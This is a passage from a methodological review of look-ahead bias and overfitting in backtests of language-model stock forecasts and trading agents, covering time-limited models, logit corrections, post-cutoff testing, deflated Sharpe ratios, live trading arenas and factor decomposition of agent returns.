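ChronoGPT-Instruct can answer a prompt, so it allows a test closer to Lopez-Lira and Tang's. He and colleagues asked it whether headlines were favourable, unfavourable or unclear for a company's stock price. They tested each year's headlines, from 2007 to July 2023, on the previous year's model, and ran the same prompt on three unrestricted models.

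| Model | Long-short return per year | Sharpe ratio | ChronoGPT's ratio as a share of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 8.17% | 0.95 | |
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat | 12.21% | 1.53 | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.58% | 1.76 | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 2.64% | 0.38 | 250% |

From the second and third rows, He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability survives without look-ahead bias. To see why they say "at least", let $c$ be the time-limited model's Sharpe ratio, $C$ the ratio the unrestricted model would have had without any later knowledge, and $b$ the amount that later knowledge adds. The researcher wants the share on the left but can only calculate the one on the right:

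$$\frac{C}{C+b} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \frac{c}{C+b}$$

Qwen and the larger Llama have more weights than ChronoGPT and were trained on far more text. If this makes them better at judging news, $c$ is smaller than $C$, and the calculated share is too low. For example, if Llama would have reached 1.40 without later knowledge, the true share would be 1.40/1.76, or 80%, and most of the gap between 0.95 and 1.76 would come from ChronoGPT's weaker language ability.

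The smallest Llama model did worse than ChronoGPT despite having seen later text, which is why the last row shows 250%, a figure that can't be read as a share. Differences in ability can thus outweigh any look-ahead effect, and more training doesn't always produce a better model. The lower bound holds only if the unrestricted model is better at judging news. That assumption would be weaker if, as He and colleagues themselves suggest is possible, a model from the right period understands phrases such as "meme stocks" better.

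The percentages are also imprecise. Over 16.6 years, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.25, so the 54% could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The remaining return may not be a usable profit either, because 8.17% a year is only about 3 basis points a day, and almost any realistic cost of trading a portfolio rebuilt daily would exceed that.

### DatedGPT with and without later knowledge

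Comparing two models from the same family removes much of the difference in ability. Yan and colleagues used DatedGPT models to score 61,290 daily sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad. They scored each set twice, once with the previous year's model and once with the 2024 model. The table shows how much the next day's return, before costs, rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in the score.

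| Model | Has seen later text | Effect on return | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DatedGPT, previous year's model | No | 28.3 bp | 3.20 |
| DatedGPT, 2024 model throughout | Yes | 33.0 bp | 3.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Yes | 29.5 bp | 3.75 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | Yes | 26.1 bp | 3.82 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Yes | 13.4 bp | 1.63 |
| PIT-4B, before instruction tuning | No | 29.6 bp | 3.37 |
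| PIT-4B, after instruction tuning | No | 5.9 bp | 0.86 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | No | 5.8 bp | 0.59 |

DatedGPT's 28.3 bp nearly matches the larger Llama's 29.5 bp, which is strong evidence that news predicted returns without help from memorisation. However, results vary widely among the other models, which limits how much such comparisons can show. Instruction tuning removed most of PIT-4B's signal in this test, but the tuned version did better than the untuned one in Kelly and colleagues' embedding test.

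With DatedGPT's 2024 model, the effect was 33.0 bp. It was 4.7 bp smaller with models trained only on text from before the test date, so 86% of it remains without later text. Look-ahead bias may not explain the whole gap, because the 2024 model also does better on general language tests. It scores 53.6% on one sentence-completion test, against 47.4% for the 2013 model.

Yan and colleagues report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 bp. It comes from the regression

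$$r = \beta_1 s^{f} + \beta_2\,(s^{b} - s^{f}) + \text{other terms}$$

where $s^f$ is the time-limited model's score and $s^b$ the 2024 model's. The premium is $\beta_2$ times the standard deviation of the difference between the scores. Rearranging gives $(\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,s^f + \beta_2\,s^b$, so $\beta_2$ is simply the weight on the 2024 model's score when both scores are in the regression. It would be positive for any second model that makes somewhat different mistakes, even one with no later knowledge, just as averaging two analysts' opinions often beats either one. A fair control would replace the 2024 model with a second time-limited model trained from a different random start. Without it, the 4.7 bp is the better guide to what later text added.

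### Correcting the answer without retraining

Training even a small model for every year takes a lot of computing. PIT-4B took about 28,000 GPU-hours. Nobody has published a series of time-limited models close to the size of the best current models. Some researchers therefore leave a large model unchanged and adjust its answers as it produces them.

These methods work on logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. If BUY and SELL are the only options and the logit of BUY is higher by 2, the probability of BUY is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%.

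Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small helper models. They fine-tune one on text the large model should forget, such as news after 2010, and the other on text it may keep. The difference between the helpers then corrects the large model:

$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{keep}} - z_{\text{forget}})$$

Suppose the large model gives BUY a lead of 2, the "forget" helper gives it a lead of 1.5 and the "keep" helper gives it none. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected lead is 0.5 and the probability of BUY falls to 62%. A second version of the method bans the tokens on which the helpers differ most.

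The method needs access to logits, helpers that use the same tokens as the large model, and text covering everything the large model should forget. It also works badly if the helpers use a different answer format. Adding two 4-billion-weight helpers to a 27-billion-weight model increases the computation per answer by about 30%.

Merchant and Levy showed that the correction sharply reduced a Gemma model's recall of company takeovers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. They also had the model pick airline stocks after removing the influence of reports from 2014 to 2016 and favouring those from 2022 to 2024. This removed outdated opinions, but a backtest needs to remove opinions from after the test date. Neither experiment shows whether a stock backtest with the corrected model would match one with a model trained only on text from before that date.

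FinCAD, the method Li and colleagues propose, uses a single model and runs it twice. The first run gets the full prompt. The second gets only the stock, the date and the task, with an instruction chosen to bring out as much memory as possible. FinCAD then combines the logits:

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{recall}}$$

The strength $\alpha$ varies by stock and date. Li and colleagues have the model complete a sentence such as "After 15 March 2019, Apple stock went" and measure how confident it is in "up" or "down". They raise $\alpha$ when the model is more confident than usual for that stock, because unusual confidence about one date suggests that it memorised the outcome. Confidence that Apple will rise on every date may only reflect a general bias towards the company. The method also needs logits, but no helper models or new training.

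The formula can leave an answer that comes entirely from memory uncorrected. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and BUY leads by 2 with the full prompt. If BUY leads by 3 from recall alone, the corrected lead falls to 4 − 3 = 1. But if it leads by exactly 2 from recall alone, the corrected lead is 4 − 2 = 2, the same as before.

In tests from 2010 to 2020 on five very large stocks, FinCAD cut the returns of Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open model, by 45% on average. In 2025, after the model's training, the average change was only +1.8%. Li and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the method mainly removes memory. But all five stocks rose enormously from 2010 to 2020, and the strategy could only buy or hold cash, so anything that made the model buy less would have reduced its returns. Even without FinCAD, Qwen earned less than holding each stock would have.

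A comparison of 11 models on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 provides better evidence. FinCAD raised the average rank correlation between the models' 2010–2020 results and their 2025 results from 0.78 to 0.85. Hiding names lowered it to 0.55, and a stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.48. However, the gain from FinCAD disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out. Li and colleagues describe FinCAD as a partial remedy.

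### Changing the text or changing the model

Engelberg, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models*, survey two strategies for addressing look-ahead bias and apply both to predicting stock returns from news. One is to anonymise the text, mainly through entity neutering, and the other is to use a model trained only on text from before the test date. They stress that whether the bias matters in a given application is an empirical question, and that answering it requires a benchmark free of the bias.

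The choice depends mostly on which loss a researcher can accept:

| Remedy | Works with today's strongest models | What it costs | What can remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the text | Yes | Details that matter for the forecast | Recognition from other clues, and general hindsight |
| Changing the model | No | Language ability | Text with wrong dates |
| Correcting the logits | Only where logits are available | Some legitimate judgement | Any memory the correction misses |

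Masking does not remove general hindsight, as in the 2007 housing article, and this is the main reason to prefer a time-limited model. But a time-limited model is a poor substitute when the question is what a particular commercial model can do, and masking is then usually the only one of these remedies available.

The two strategies also work well together, because running a time-limited model both named and blind gives the same kind of memory-free baseline as runs after a current model's cutoff, but over many years instead of a few months. The baseline is only a rough guide to a current model, because a stronger model may make more use of the details that masking removes.

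### Why the bias is modest in some tests and large in others

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the size of look-ahead bias depends on the task. It contrasts the modest bias that He and colleagues found for next-day returns with much larger effects elsewhere. Sarkar and Vafa, for instance, found clear traces of later knowledge in forecasts of company risks and election winners, and trading agents have done much worse in periods after their models' training cutoffs.

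These findings are compatible because memory helps much more with some of these tasks than with others. Thousands of articles report who won an election or that a pandemic struck in 2020, but hardly any report how a small company's shares moved the day after a routine announcement. Knowing that a company did well over the following five years also helps little in predicting the next day's return, but it is very useful to an agent deciding whether to hold Nvidia for a decade.

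The effect of memorisation also depends on how a test uses the model. The embedding test by He and colleagues feeds the model's embeddings into a regression fitted to earlier returns. The regression can use a general link between a type of news and later returns, but it has no simple way to extract a remembered price move for one stock on one day. A model asked directly about a famous stock can much more easily use what it remembers.

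These modest estimates may not apply to current models, mainly because the models tested were small. The largest unrestricted model in these comparisons has 8 billion weights, and small models memorise few individual returns. For Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, Gao and colleagues' results suggested that roughly a third of the headline score's effect could come from memory, against about a seventh in the DatedGPT comparison. The two tests use different headlines and methods, so size may not explain the whole difference. But a researcher who backtests a much larger model on well-known stocks should expect more bias than comparisons with time-limited models have shown so far.

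## Testing after the cutoff: how much data a verdict needs

The remedies so far all try to make old data usable, and each leaves some doubt about what the model remembers. Testing on a clean window after the cutoff is more direct, because the outcomes did not exist when training ended, but for a current model that window is very short. For example, the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 run to June 2026. With a three-month margin, a test would start in October 2026 and cover about two months by early December.

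By the time the test window has grown to a year, the developer has also probably released a successor whose training data cover part of that year, so the window no longer falls entirely after the new model's cutoff. Xu and colleagues point out that each new version must be checked against every period a researcher wants to reuse. They found that the longest continuous test lasted under a year in eight of the ten studies using real market prices where they could measure its length.

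### Keeping the model fixed

Like the recall probe, a test on archived news needs a fixed model version with web search switched off. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and the update may include newer training text, so it is worth storing the version's identifier with every answer and repeating the probe if the identifier changes.

If the model instead makes its forecasts before the outcome exists, and the researcher saves each one with the time it was made, model updates and web searches cannot introduce look-ahead bias, but they still change what the test measures. If the researcher always uses the newest version, a year of forecasts will come from several versions, and the good months may have come from one that is no longer available. Nobody can repeat the test either, because the web pages and search rankings will have changed, so the researcher should save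 the pages the model read along with its answers.

### How many years?

The t-statistic of a strategy's average return is roughly

$$t \approx S \times \sqrt{Y}$$

where $S$ is the yearly Sharpe ratio and $Y$ the number of years. A strategy with a ratio of 1 needs four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. A nine-month test needs a ratio of 2/√0.75, or 2.3.

Even these figures are optimistic for planning a test. If the true ratio is 1, the measured t-statistic after four years will be below 2 about half the time by chance. The last column shows how long a test must run to have an 80% chance of reaching 2.

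| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Time until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Time for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 11 months |

The GPT-4 headline test does well by this standard before trading costs. Its Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over 670 trading days gives a t-statistic of 4.8. With costs of 10 bp per round trip, the Sharpe ratio falls to 1.29 and the t-statistic to 2.1.

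Ten thousand headlines from 100 days contain far fewer than 10,000 independent observations, because many stocks move together on the same day. A broader portfolio can still raise the Sharpe ratio by averaging out the luck of individual companies, which shortens the test needed.

### The best of many tries

All of this assumes that the researcher tested one strategy. Suppose instead that someone tries 100 prompts, none of which has any skill, on one year of data. Each measured Sharpe ratio is then a random draw around zero with a standard error of about 1. If the draws are independent, the best of $N$ tries will on average show

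$$S_0 = \sigma_S\left[0.423\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + 0.577\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the ratios across tries, $e$ is about 2.718 and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 100 tries, the two terms come to 0.98 and 1.55, so the best useless prompt shows a ratio of about 2.5.

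| Tries without skill | Best ratio over nine months | Over one year | Over four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Short windows and many tries make a bad combination, and tests after the cutoff easily end up with both.

Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations, each run five times. The number of tries is 12 if the researcher picks the configuration with the best average, and 60 if they pick the best single run. The reruns show how much the model's answers vary, but they don't lengthen the test because they all use the same market history. Similar prompts give similar trades, so the number of independent tries is usually smaller than the count.

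Published work rarely corrects its results for the number of tries, and none of the 18 studies in the review did so. The risk setting for FinMem, a well-known trading agent, was chosen because it gave the highest return in the test period itself.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, is one such correction. It is the probability score

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(s-s_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3 s+\frac{g_4-1}{4}s^2}}\right)$$

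Here $s$ is the daily Sharpe ratio of the chosen strategy, $s_0$ the daily version of the threshold above and $T$ the number of days. The denominator adjusts for lopsided returns ($g_3$, the skewness) and for frequent extreme ones ($g_4$, the kurtosis). The usual pass mark is 0.95. An annual Sharpe ratio of 3.0 measured over one year scores more than 0.99 if only one strategy was tried. If it was the best of 100 strategies, it exceeds the threshold by about half a standard error and scores 0.68.

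The probability of backtest overfitting is another way to measure the same problem. In its standard form, the researcher cuts the data into 16 blocks, picks eight, and finds the strategy that did best on them. The researcher then ranks that strategy against the others on the remaining eight blocks. After repeating this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks, the researcher calculates the share of cases in which the winner fell below the median. A high share means that doing well in one part of the data was a poor guide to results in the rest. A low share does not mean that the winner makes money, because it may only be better than other poor strategies.

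### Letting a language model search, and counting

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied both measures to strategies invented by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model built each strategy from a fixed set of price and volume signals, and the program logged every attempt. The search used data on large US stocks from 2017 to 2021. Data from 2022 to 2025 were held out for testing, which included trading costs.

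| | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Return, 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best strategy in a log of 102 trials | 1.69 | 0.18 | 4.7% |
| Holding all the stocks equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Holding SPY | 0.98 | 0.67 | 51.5% |

The strategy's deflated score was 0.86, below the pass mark, even though its 1.69 exceeded the threshold of 1.21 for that search and could have been a paper's headline result. The probability of overfitting was only 0.01 because the strategy kept its rank among others that mostly lost money.

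Claude Sonnet 5 did worse in a second search, where its best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33. The held-out years came before that model's stated cutoff of January 2026, so any memory of them should have helped it.

Gencay rejected every strategy the models found, including some that might be real. In five smaller searches, GPT-4.1 repeatedly found the same kind of strategy, and all five winners made money in the held-out years, with ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. Four years is too short to confirm ratios of that size, since the t-statistic would be about 1.3. The method can certify a portfolio when it has enough data. On a separate set of 39 exchange-traded funds with nine held-out years, it certified two passive portfolios, SPY, with a ratio of 0.85, and an equal holding of all 39 funds, with 0.71. A positive return alone is weak evidence, since a portfolio with random weights also gained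 23% over those nine years.

Correcting for the number of tries does not remove look-ahead bias. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and its deflated score, which includes the correction, was 1.00.

These experiments gave the models no news, so they are not evidence about reading headlines. The advice on planning still applies to tests that use headlines. If researchers choose a single strategy in advance, the threshold $s_0$ falls to zero and a shorter test is enough. Dehkordi and colleagues followed this approach when they registered their trading rules before looking at the 2026 results.

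### A thousand stocks every night

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) report the most favourable forward-looking result. From April 2025, they asked a leading US model each night to rate every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies, from −5 to +5. The model searched the web and chose its own sources. The test portfolio held the 20 top-rated stocks from the next open until the following open. By January 2026 it had gained about 50%, against 26% for the index.

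Look-ahead bias cannot explain the gain, because the forecasts came before the outcomes. Chen and Pu always used the newest version of the model, so the gain comes from a series of versions.

How strong the result is depends on which part of the paper one reads, as the text and the tables disagree:

| Top 20, daily rating | Text | Tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha per day | 0.184% (t = 2.46) | 0.334% (t = 2.96) |
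| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 2.43 | 3.23 |
| Ratio times the square root of years (158 days) | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The tables also give an average return of 0.370% a day, which would compound to more than 70% over 158 days. The 50% gain seems to fit the lower figures better. Those figures put the Sharpe ratio just below the 2.5 needed for a test of this length.

The alpha may also be too high because of a mismatch in timing. The portfolio's returns run from open to open, whereas the standard data on market and style returns run from close to close. If Chen and Pu used the standard data, each day's portfolio return only partly overlaps with the market return it is compared with, and the regression will understate the exposure to the market. The regression puts $\beta$ at about 0.35, which is oddly low for 20 large growth stocks. The tables imply that the market rose by about 0.15% a day. With a true $\beta$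 of 1, the alpha would be lower by about 0.1 percentage points a day, roughly half of the 0.184%, though the portfolio would still have beaten the index.

Picking the best of several results can also inflate measured performance. Chen and Pu tested ratings for four horizons, and the daily ratings did best by far, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.23 against 1.41 for the weekly ratings. The best of four independent strategies with no skill would reach about 1.3 on average over 158 days. The correction here should be smaller than that, because the daily and weekly ratings are almost identical (correlation 0.97).

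Trading costs are less likely to erase the profit here than in the headline test. On average, 57% of the 20 stocks changed each day, so with an alpha of 18.4 bp, the strategy breaks even at a round-trip cost of roughly 32 bp, and these stocks are cheap to trade.

Chen and Pu conclude that the model can pick winners but not losers. They suggest this is because good news is clear, while companies and social media obscure bad news. The 20 lowest-rated stocks had an alpha of −0.129% a day, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but with so little data the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.38% to +0.12%. The model's skill with winners (0.334%) exceeds its apparent skill with losers (0.129%) by only about 1.2 standard errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

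The pattern is also the opposite of the one in the GPT-4 headline test, where most of the profit came from bad news about small companies. It is more consistent with the results of Dehkordi and colleagues, who found no link between ratings and returns after the open. Across all 1,000 stocks, Chen and Pu's ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with the next return, and their whole result depends on the stocks at the top of the list.

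### Portfolios for households

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, also collected forecasts day by day, but asked the kind of question an ordinary investor might ask. From 22 August 2025, they asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for portfolios meant to beat a market index over one year. They found no statistically significant abnormal returns.

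Over six months, the portfolios' raw returns beat the S&P 500 by a statistically significant 1.748 percentage points. To find out why, Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with a group of companies of similar size, recent returns and ratio of book value to market value. The excess return shrank to 0.644 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The models had mostly chosen large technology companies that were already rising and often in the news. ChatGPT 5.0 put 18% to 20% of the money into Nvidia, and Gemini held a median of 4.5 stocks. The unconstrained portfolios had an average $\beta$ of 1.6, so they should beat the index in any rising market.

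This only partly contradicts Chen and Pu, whose ratings for the coming quarter also produced no significant alpha. Neither study found measurable skill in recommendations for longer horizons, but neither has enough data to rule out modest skill. Six-month returns from portfolios started on neighbouring days overlap almost entirely, and less than a year of data contains at most one full six-month period and part of another.

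### Live trading arenas

In a live arena, several models trade at the same time under the same rules, with real or simulated money. Since future prices do not exist yet, an arena rules out memorised outcomes and misdated inputs. Good results can still come from luck, including a lucky exposure to the market.

The best-known one is Alpha Arena, run by the US laboratory Nof1. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on its first two contests, each of six models received $10,000 in October 2025 to trade cryptocurrency contracts, with borrowing of up to 20 times their stake. They saw prices and orders but no news. After 17 days, the results were:

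| Model | Return |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

A model would need a yearly Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2 after 17 days. The losses do show that heavy borrowing and frequent trading are expensive. Gemini made 238 trades and Qwen only 43.

The second contest, in November and December 2025, used tokens that track US technology stocks. Eight models each traded under four sets of rules, and only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. Grok 4.20 came first, with a return of 34.6% under its best set of rules and 12.1% over all four. Qwen, the earlier winner, made 1,418 trades under the rules that suited Grok best. Sina also reports that small changes in a prompt's wording sharply altered how often the models traded and how much they bet, so a ranking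 under one prompt may not hold under another. The next season had not begun by late November 2026.

In a more recent test at the University of Hong Kong, ten models traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index on live data from April 2026. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that returns after six weeks ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, which had come second in the first Alpha Arena. The school warns that six weeks is only a snapshot.

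Awesome Capital's *Wall Street keeps testing AI traders* (2026) cites a tally of 11 public contests by the research blog Flat Circle. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable winner is very weak evidence of skill, because if eight models each had an even, independent chance of a profit, at least one would succeed 99.6% of the time. The losing medians are more informative, though many of the contests overlapped in time and some shared the same models. The blog's author, Jim Moran, considers most of these experiments too short and noisy for firm conclusions, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

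Academic arenas have produced similar results and are better documented. *AI-Trader* (2025) covers US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and finds poor returns and weak risk management in most agents. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models for about 50 days on US stocks and prediction markets, but its simulated trades left out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduces Agent Market Arena, which fixes the starting capital and the daily trading time and logs every decision. The arena was two months old at publication and covered two stocks and two cryptocurrencies.

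Nobody can rerun a live trading arena to check a surprising winner, and by the time anyone replays the prices, newer models may have been trained on them. Organisers can reduce the problem by running several copies of each model at the same time, which shows how much of the gap between models comes from randomness in their answers, but only more months of trading can show how much comes from the market.

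### Why a drop after the cutoff is not proof of memorisation

Xu and colleagues argue that a drop in a strategy's performance after the cutoff cannot by itself identify the cause, because the market changed as well. They are objecting to the common argument that if a strategy does well before the cutoff and badly after it, the earlier profits came from memory.

The drop after the cutoff is often not statistically significant. Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over the four years before the cutoff and 0.3 over the nine months after it. The standard errors are 0.5 and about 1.15, so the difference of 1.2 is less than its own standard error of about 1.25.

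Gencay's results show that performance can drop sharply between two periods with no cutoff between them. The best strategy from Claude Sonnet 5 went from a small gain to a loss, although both periods were before the model's stated cutoff. Choosing the best of many strategies makes such a fall likely, because part of the winner's result was luck. Market conditions also changed, with the ratio for holding all the stocks falling from 1.15 to 0.60.

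A better test compares two models with different cutoffs on the same headlines. Suppose an older model's training ended in 2024 and a newer one's in December 2025:

| Share of directions right | 2025 headlines | 2026 headlines | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer model | 57% | 52% | 5 points |
| Older model | 53% | 51% | 2 points |

In this invented example, the older model could not have memorised the outcomes in either year, so its drop of 2 points measures how much harder the market became to predict. The other 3 points of the newer model's drop come from memory and other hindsight about 2025, assuming the change in the market affected both models equally. Each of the four accuracy figures has its own sampling error, so this comparison needs even more data than a test of one model.

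## Trading agents: separating stock picking from market exposure and memory

The systems competing in these live arenas are trading agents, as are many of the systems in published backtests. In a headline test, the model scores every stock and a fixed rule determines the trades. An agent also decides how much money to invest, when to hold cash and how long to keep each stock, so a good return may have little to do with which stocks it picked.

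### What the published record leaves open

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies. Of the 16 that needed to address what the model might remember of the test period, 11 reported nothing about it and five gave partial information. Seven of 14 papers did not mention trading costs, which can greatly change a result. The review cites a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system of several cooperating language models, in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio on five stocks from 0.43 to 0.22.

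Xu and colleagues picked the 18 papers by hand, so these counts don't show how common the gaps are across the field.

*Profit Mirage* tried to measure how much memory matters. It ran five published agents, including FinMem and TradingAgents, on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. Their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

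This still compares only one half-year with another. Over half a year, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 2. A fall from 3 to 1.3 would be less than one standard error. All five agents used the same model and chose from the same stocks, so their five declines provide little more evidence than one would.

Some of the paper's other results don't fit its conclusion that the profits vanish. In a later test, from July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents earned more than buying and holding on all six assets, for example 59% against 28% on Nvidia. Results from six well-known assets over one year don't prove skill, though.

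*Profit Mirage* also changed the agents' inputs, for instance by deleting earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones, at 30 dates for each of ten large US stocks. The agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions. Agents relying on memory would produce this result, but so would agents that nearly always recommend buying. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper used only earlier dates.

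Its training experiment provides more direct evidence. Further training on 2020 to 2022 data for 30 large US companies raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on those stocks in early 2022 from 52% to 72%, but its accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. Learning past outcomes can therefore improve backtest results while making real forecasts worse. The experiment can't measure how much ordinary pretraining has this effect.

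### Longer tests of the same agents

Earlier studies often tested agents on a few stocks for a few months. FinMem was tested on five stocks over six months, and TradingAgents on three stocks over three months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built FINSABER to test such agents on more than 100 stocks between 2004 and 2024, including companies that were later delisted. They conclude that most of the reported advantage disappears in this broader, longer test. The agents were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when markets fell.

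Nearly all of those 20 years fall within the language models' training period, so memory should have helped the agents. This makes their poor results more convincing.

Li and colleagues also reran FinMem on its original test period, October 2022 to April 2023. The table gives the total return on each stock.

| Stock | FinMem, as published | Rerun with GPT-4o | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Buy and hold |
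| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | 61.8% | 5.3% | 19.9% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 16.2% | 32.5% | 43.1% |
| Amazon | 4.9% | −20.1% | 2.8% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | 12.8% | −7.1% | 21.2% |

All eight reruns earned less than the published figure. Earlier papers had left out details such as trading costs, so the FINSABER team had to make its own assumptions. The choice of language model also matters. The smaller GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o on three of the four stocks, which suggests that much of the variation is luck.

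### From a prompt to an order

Wang's rta-bench-1, the benchmark that replays headlines by publication time, gives each agent a $100,000 account. Wang describes how the model's answers become trades:

1. After every fifth close, a program writes a prompt. It covers the state of the market, the agent's cash and holdings, and each of the 56 stocks, with recent returns, technical indicators and up to three headlines from the previous 72 hours.
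2. The model replies with a list of orders, such as "buy Harrow up to 10% of the account" or "sell half of Pell". An empty list leaves the portfolio unchanged.
3. The program checks the orders against the rules. An agent can hold at most ten stocks and can't sell short. If the program cannot read a reply, the agent keeps what it has.
4. The orders fill at the next open. Each fill costs 5 basis points, plus a tenth of the overnight price gap and an allowance for the order's own effect on the price.

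The model can thus raise the account's return by holding more stock in a rising market, without any skill at choosing between stocks.

### Dividing up the return

Wang separates these effects by running the alpha regression on the account's daily returns, with the three style terms added to the market:

$$r_t - r_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta_M M_t + \beta_S S_t + \beta_G G_t + \beta_W W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

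Here $M$ is the return of SPY minus that of Treasury bills, $S$ is the return of small companies minus that of SPY, and $G$ is the return of the Nasdaq 100 minus that of SPY. $W$ is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers.

Suppose an agent earns 9% above Treasury bills in a year when $M$ is 12% and $G$ is 6%. If its $\beta_M$ is 0.5 and its $\beta_G$ is 0.25, with no exposure to the other two factors, the division looks like this:

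| Part of the return | Calculation | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market exposure | 0.5 × 12% | 6.0% |
| Growth exposure | 0.25 × 6% | 1.5% |
| Alpha | remainder | 1.5% |

The agent's 9% return is after costs, so if trading cost 1%, its decisions earned 2.5% beyond the factors before costs and 1.5% after. In a typical run of rta-bench-1, the standard error of a one-year alpha was about 7.2 percentage points, so an alpha of 1.5% is indistinguishable from zero and may be luck.

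This regression has no separate term for memory. If a model has memorised Nvidia's rise, the resulting gain will appear mostly as alpha, while if it has memorised only that growth stocks did well, the gain will appear through $\beta_G$. A model that has memorised a crash may hold cash at the right time, which can also appear as alpha because the regression assumes constant exposures. Even a significant alpha could come from memory, so the researcher still needs to compare named runs with blind runs, and dates before the cutoff with dates after it.

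Wang also tests individual decisions by replacing each stock that an agent bought or sold with a random stock from the same sector, keeping the day and direction of the trade, and repeating this 1,000 times. Suppose an agent buys a bank that beats SPY by 1% over the next five days. If the other banks on the list beat SPY by 1.5% on average, a random choice among them would have done better on average. This comparison removes the sector's return and most of the advantage of using a list of today's successful companies. It doesn't measure skill at choosing sectors, so Wang also swaps stocks across all sectors.

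### What 91 runs earned

Wang tested six models from four vendors on 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026, in 91 runs. The table shows average returns in the blind runs, where the agents saw no company names or dates.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
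| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9% | −5.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |
| SPY | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |

All six models beat SPY in 2022, at least partly because the agents kept only 44% of their money in stocks on average that year and so lost less when the market fell. Their results that year are therefore weak evidence of skill. In the other two years, low exposure to stocks usually cost them money. Their timing was poor in the 2020 crash. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

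The trend-following rule earned more than any model's average in 2020 and 2026. This is weak evidence for trend following, because the rule was the best of the benchmark's five simple rules and another lost 6.5% in 2026.

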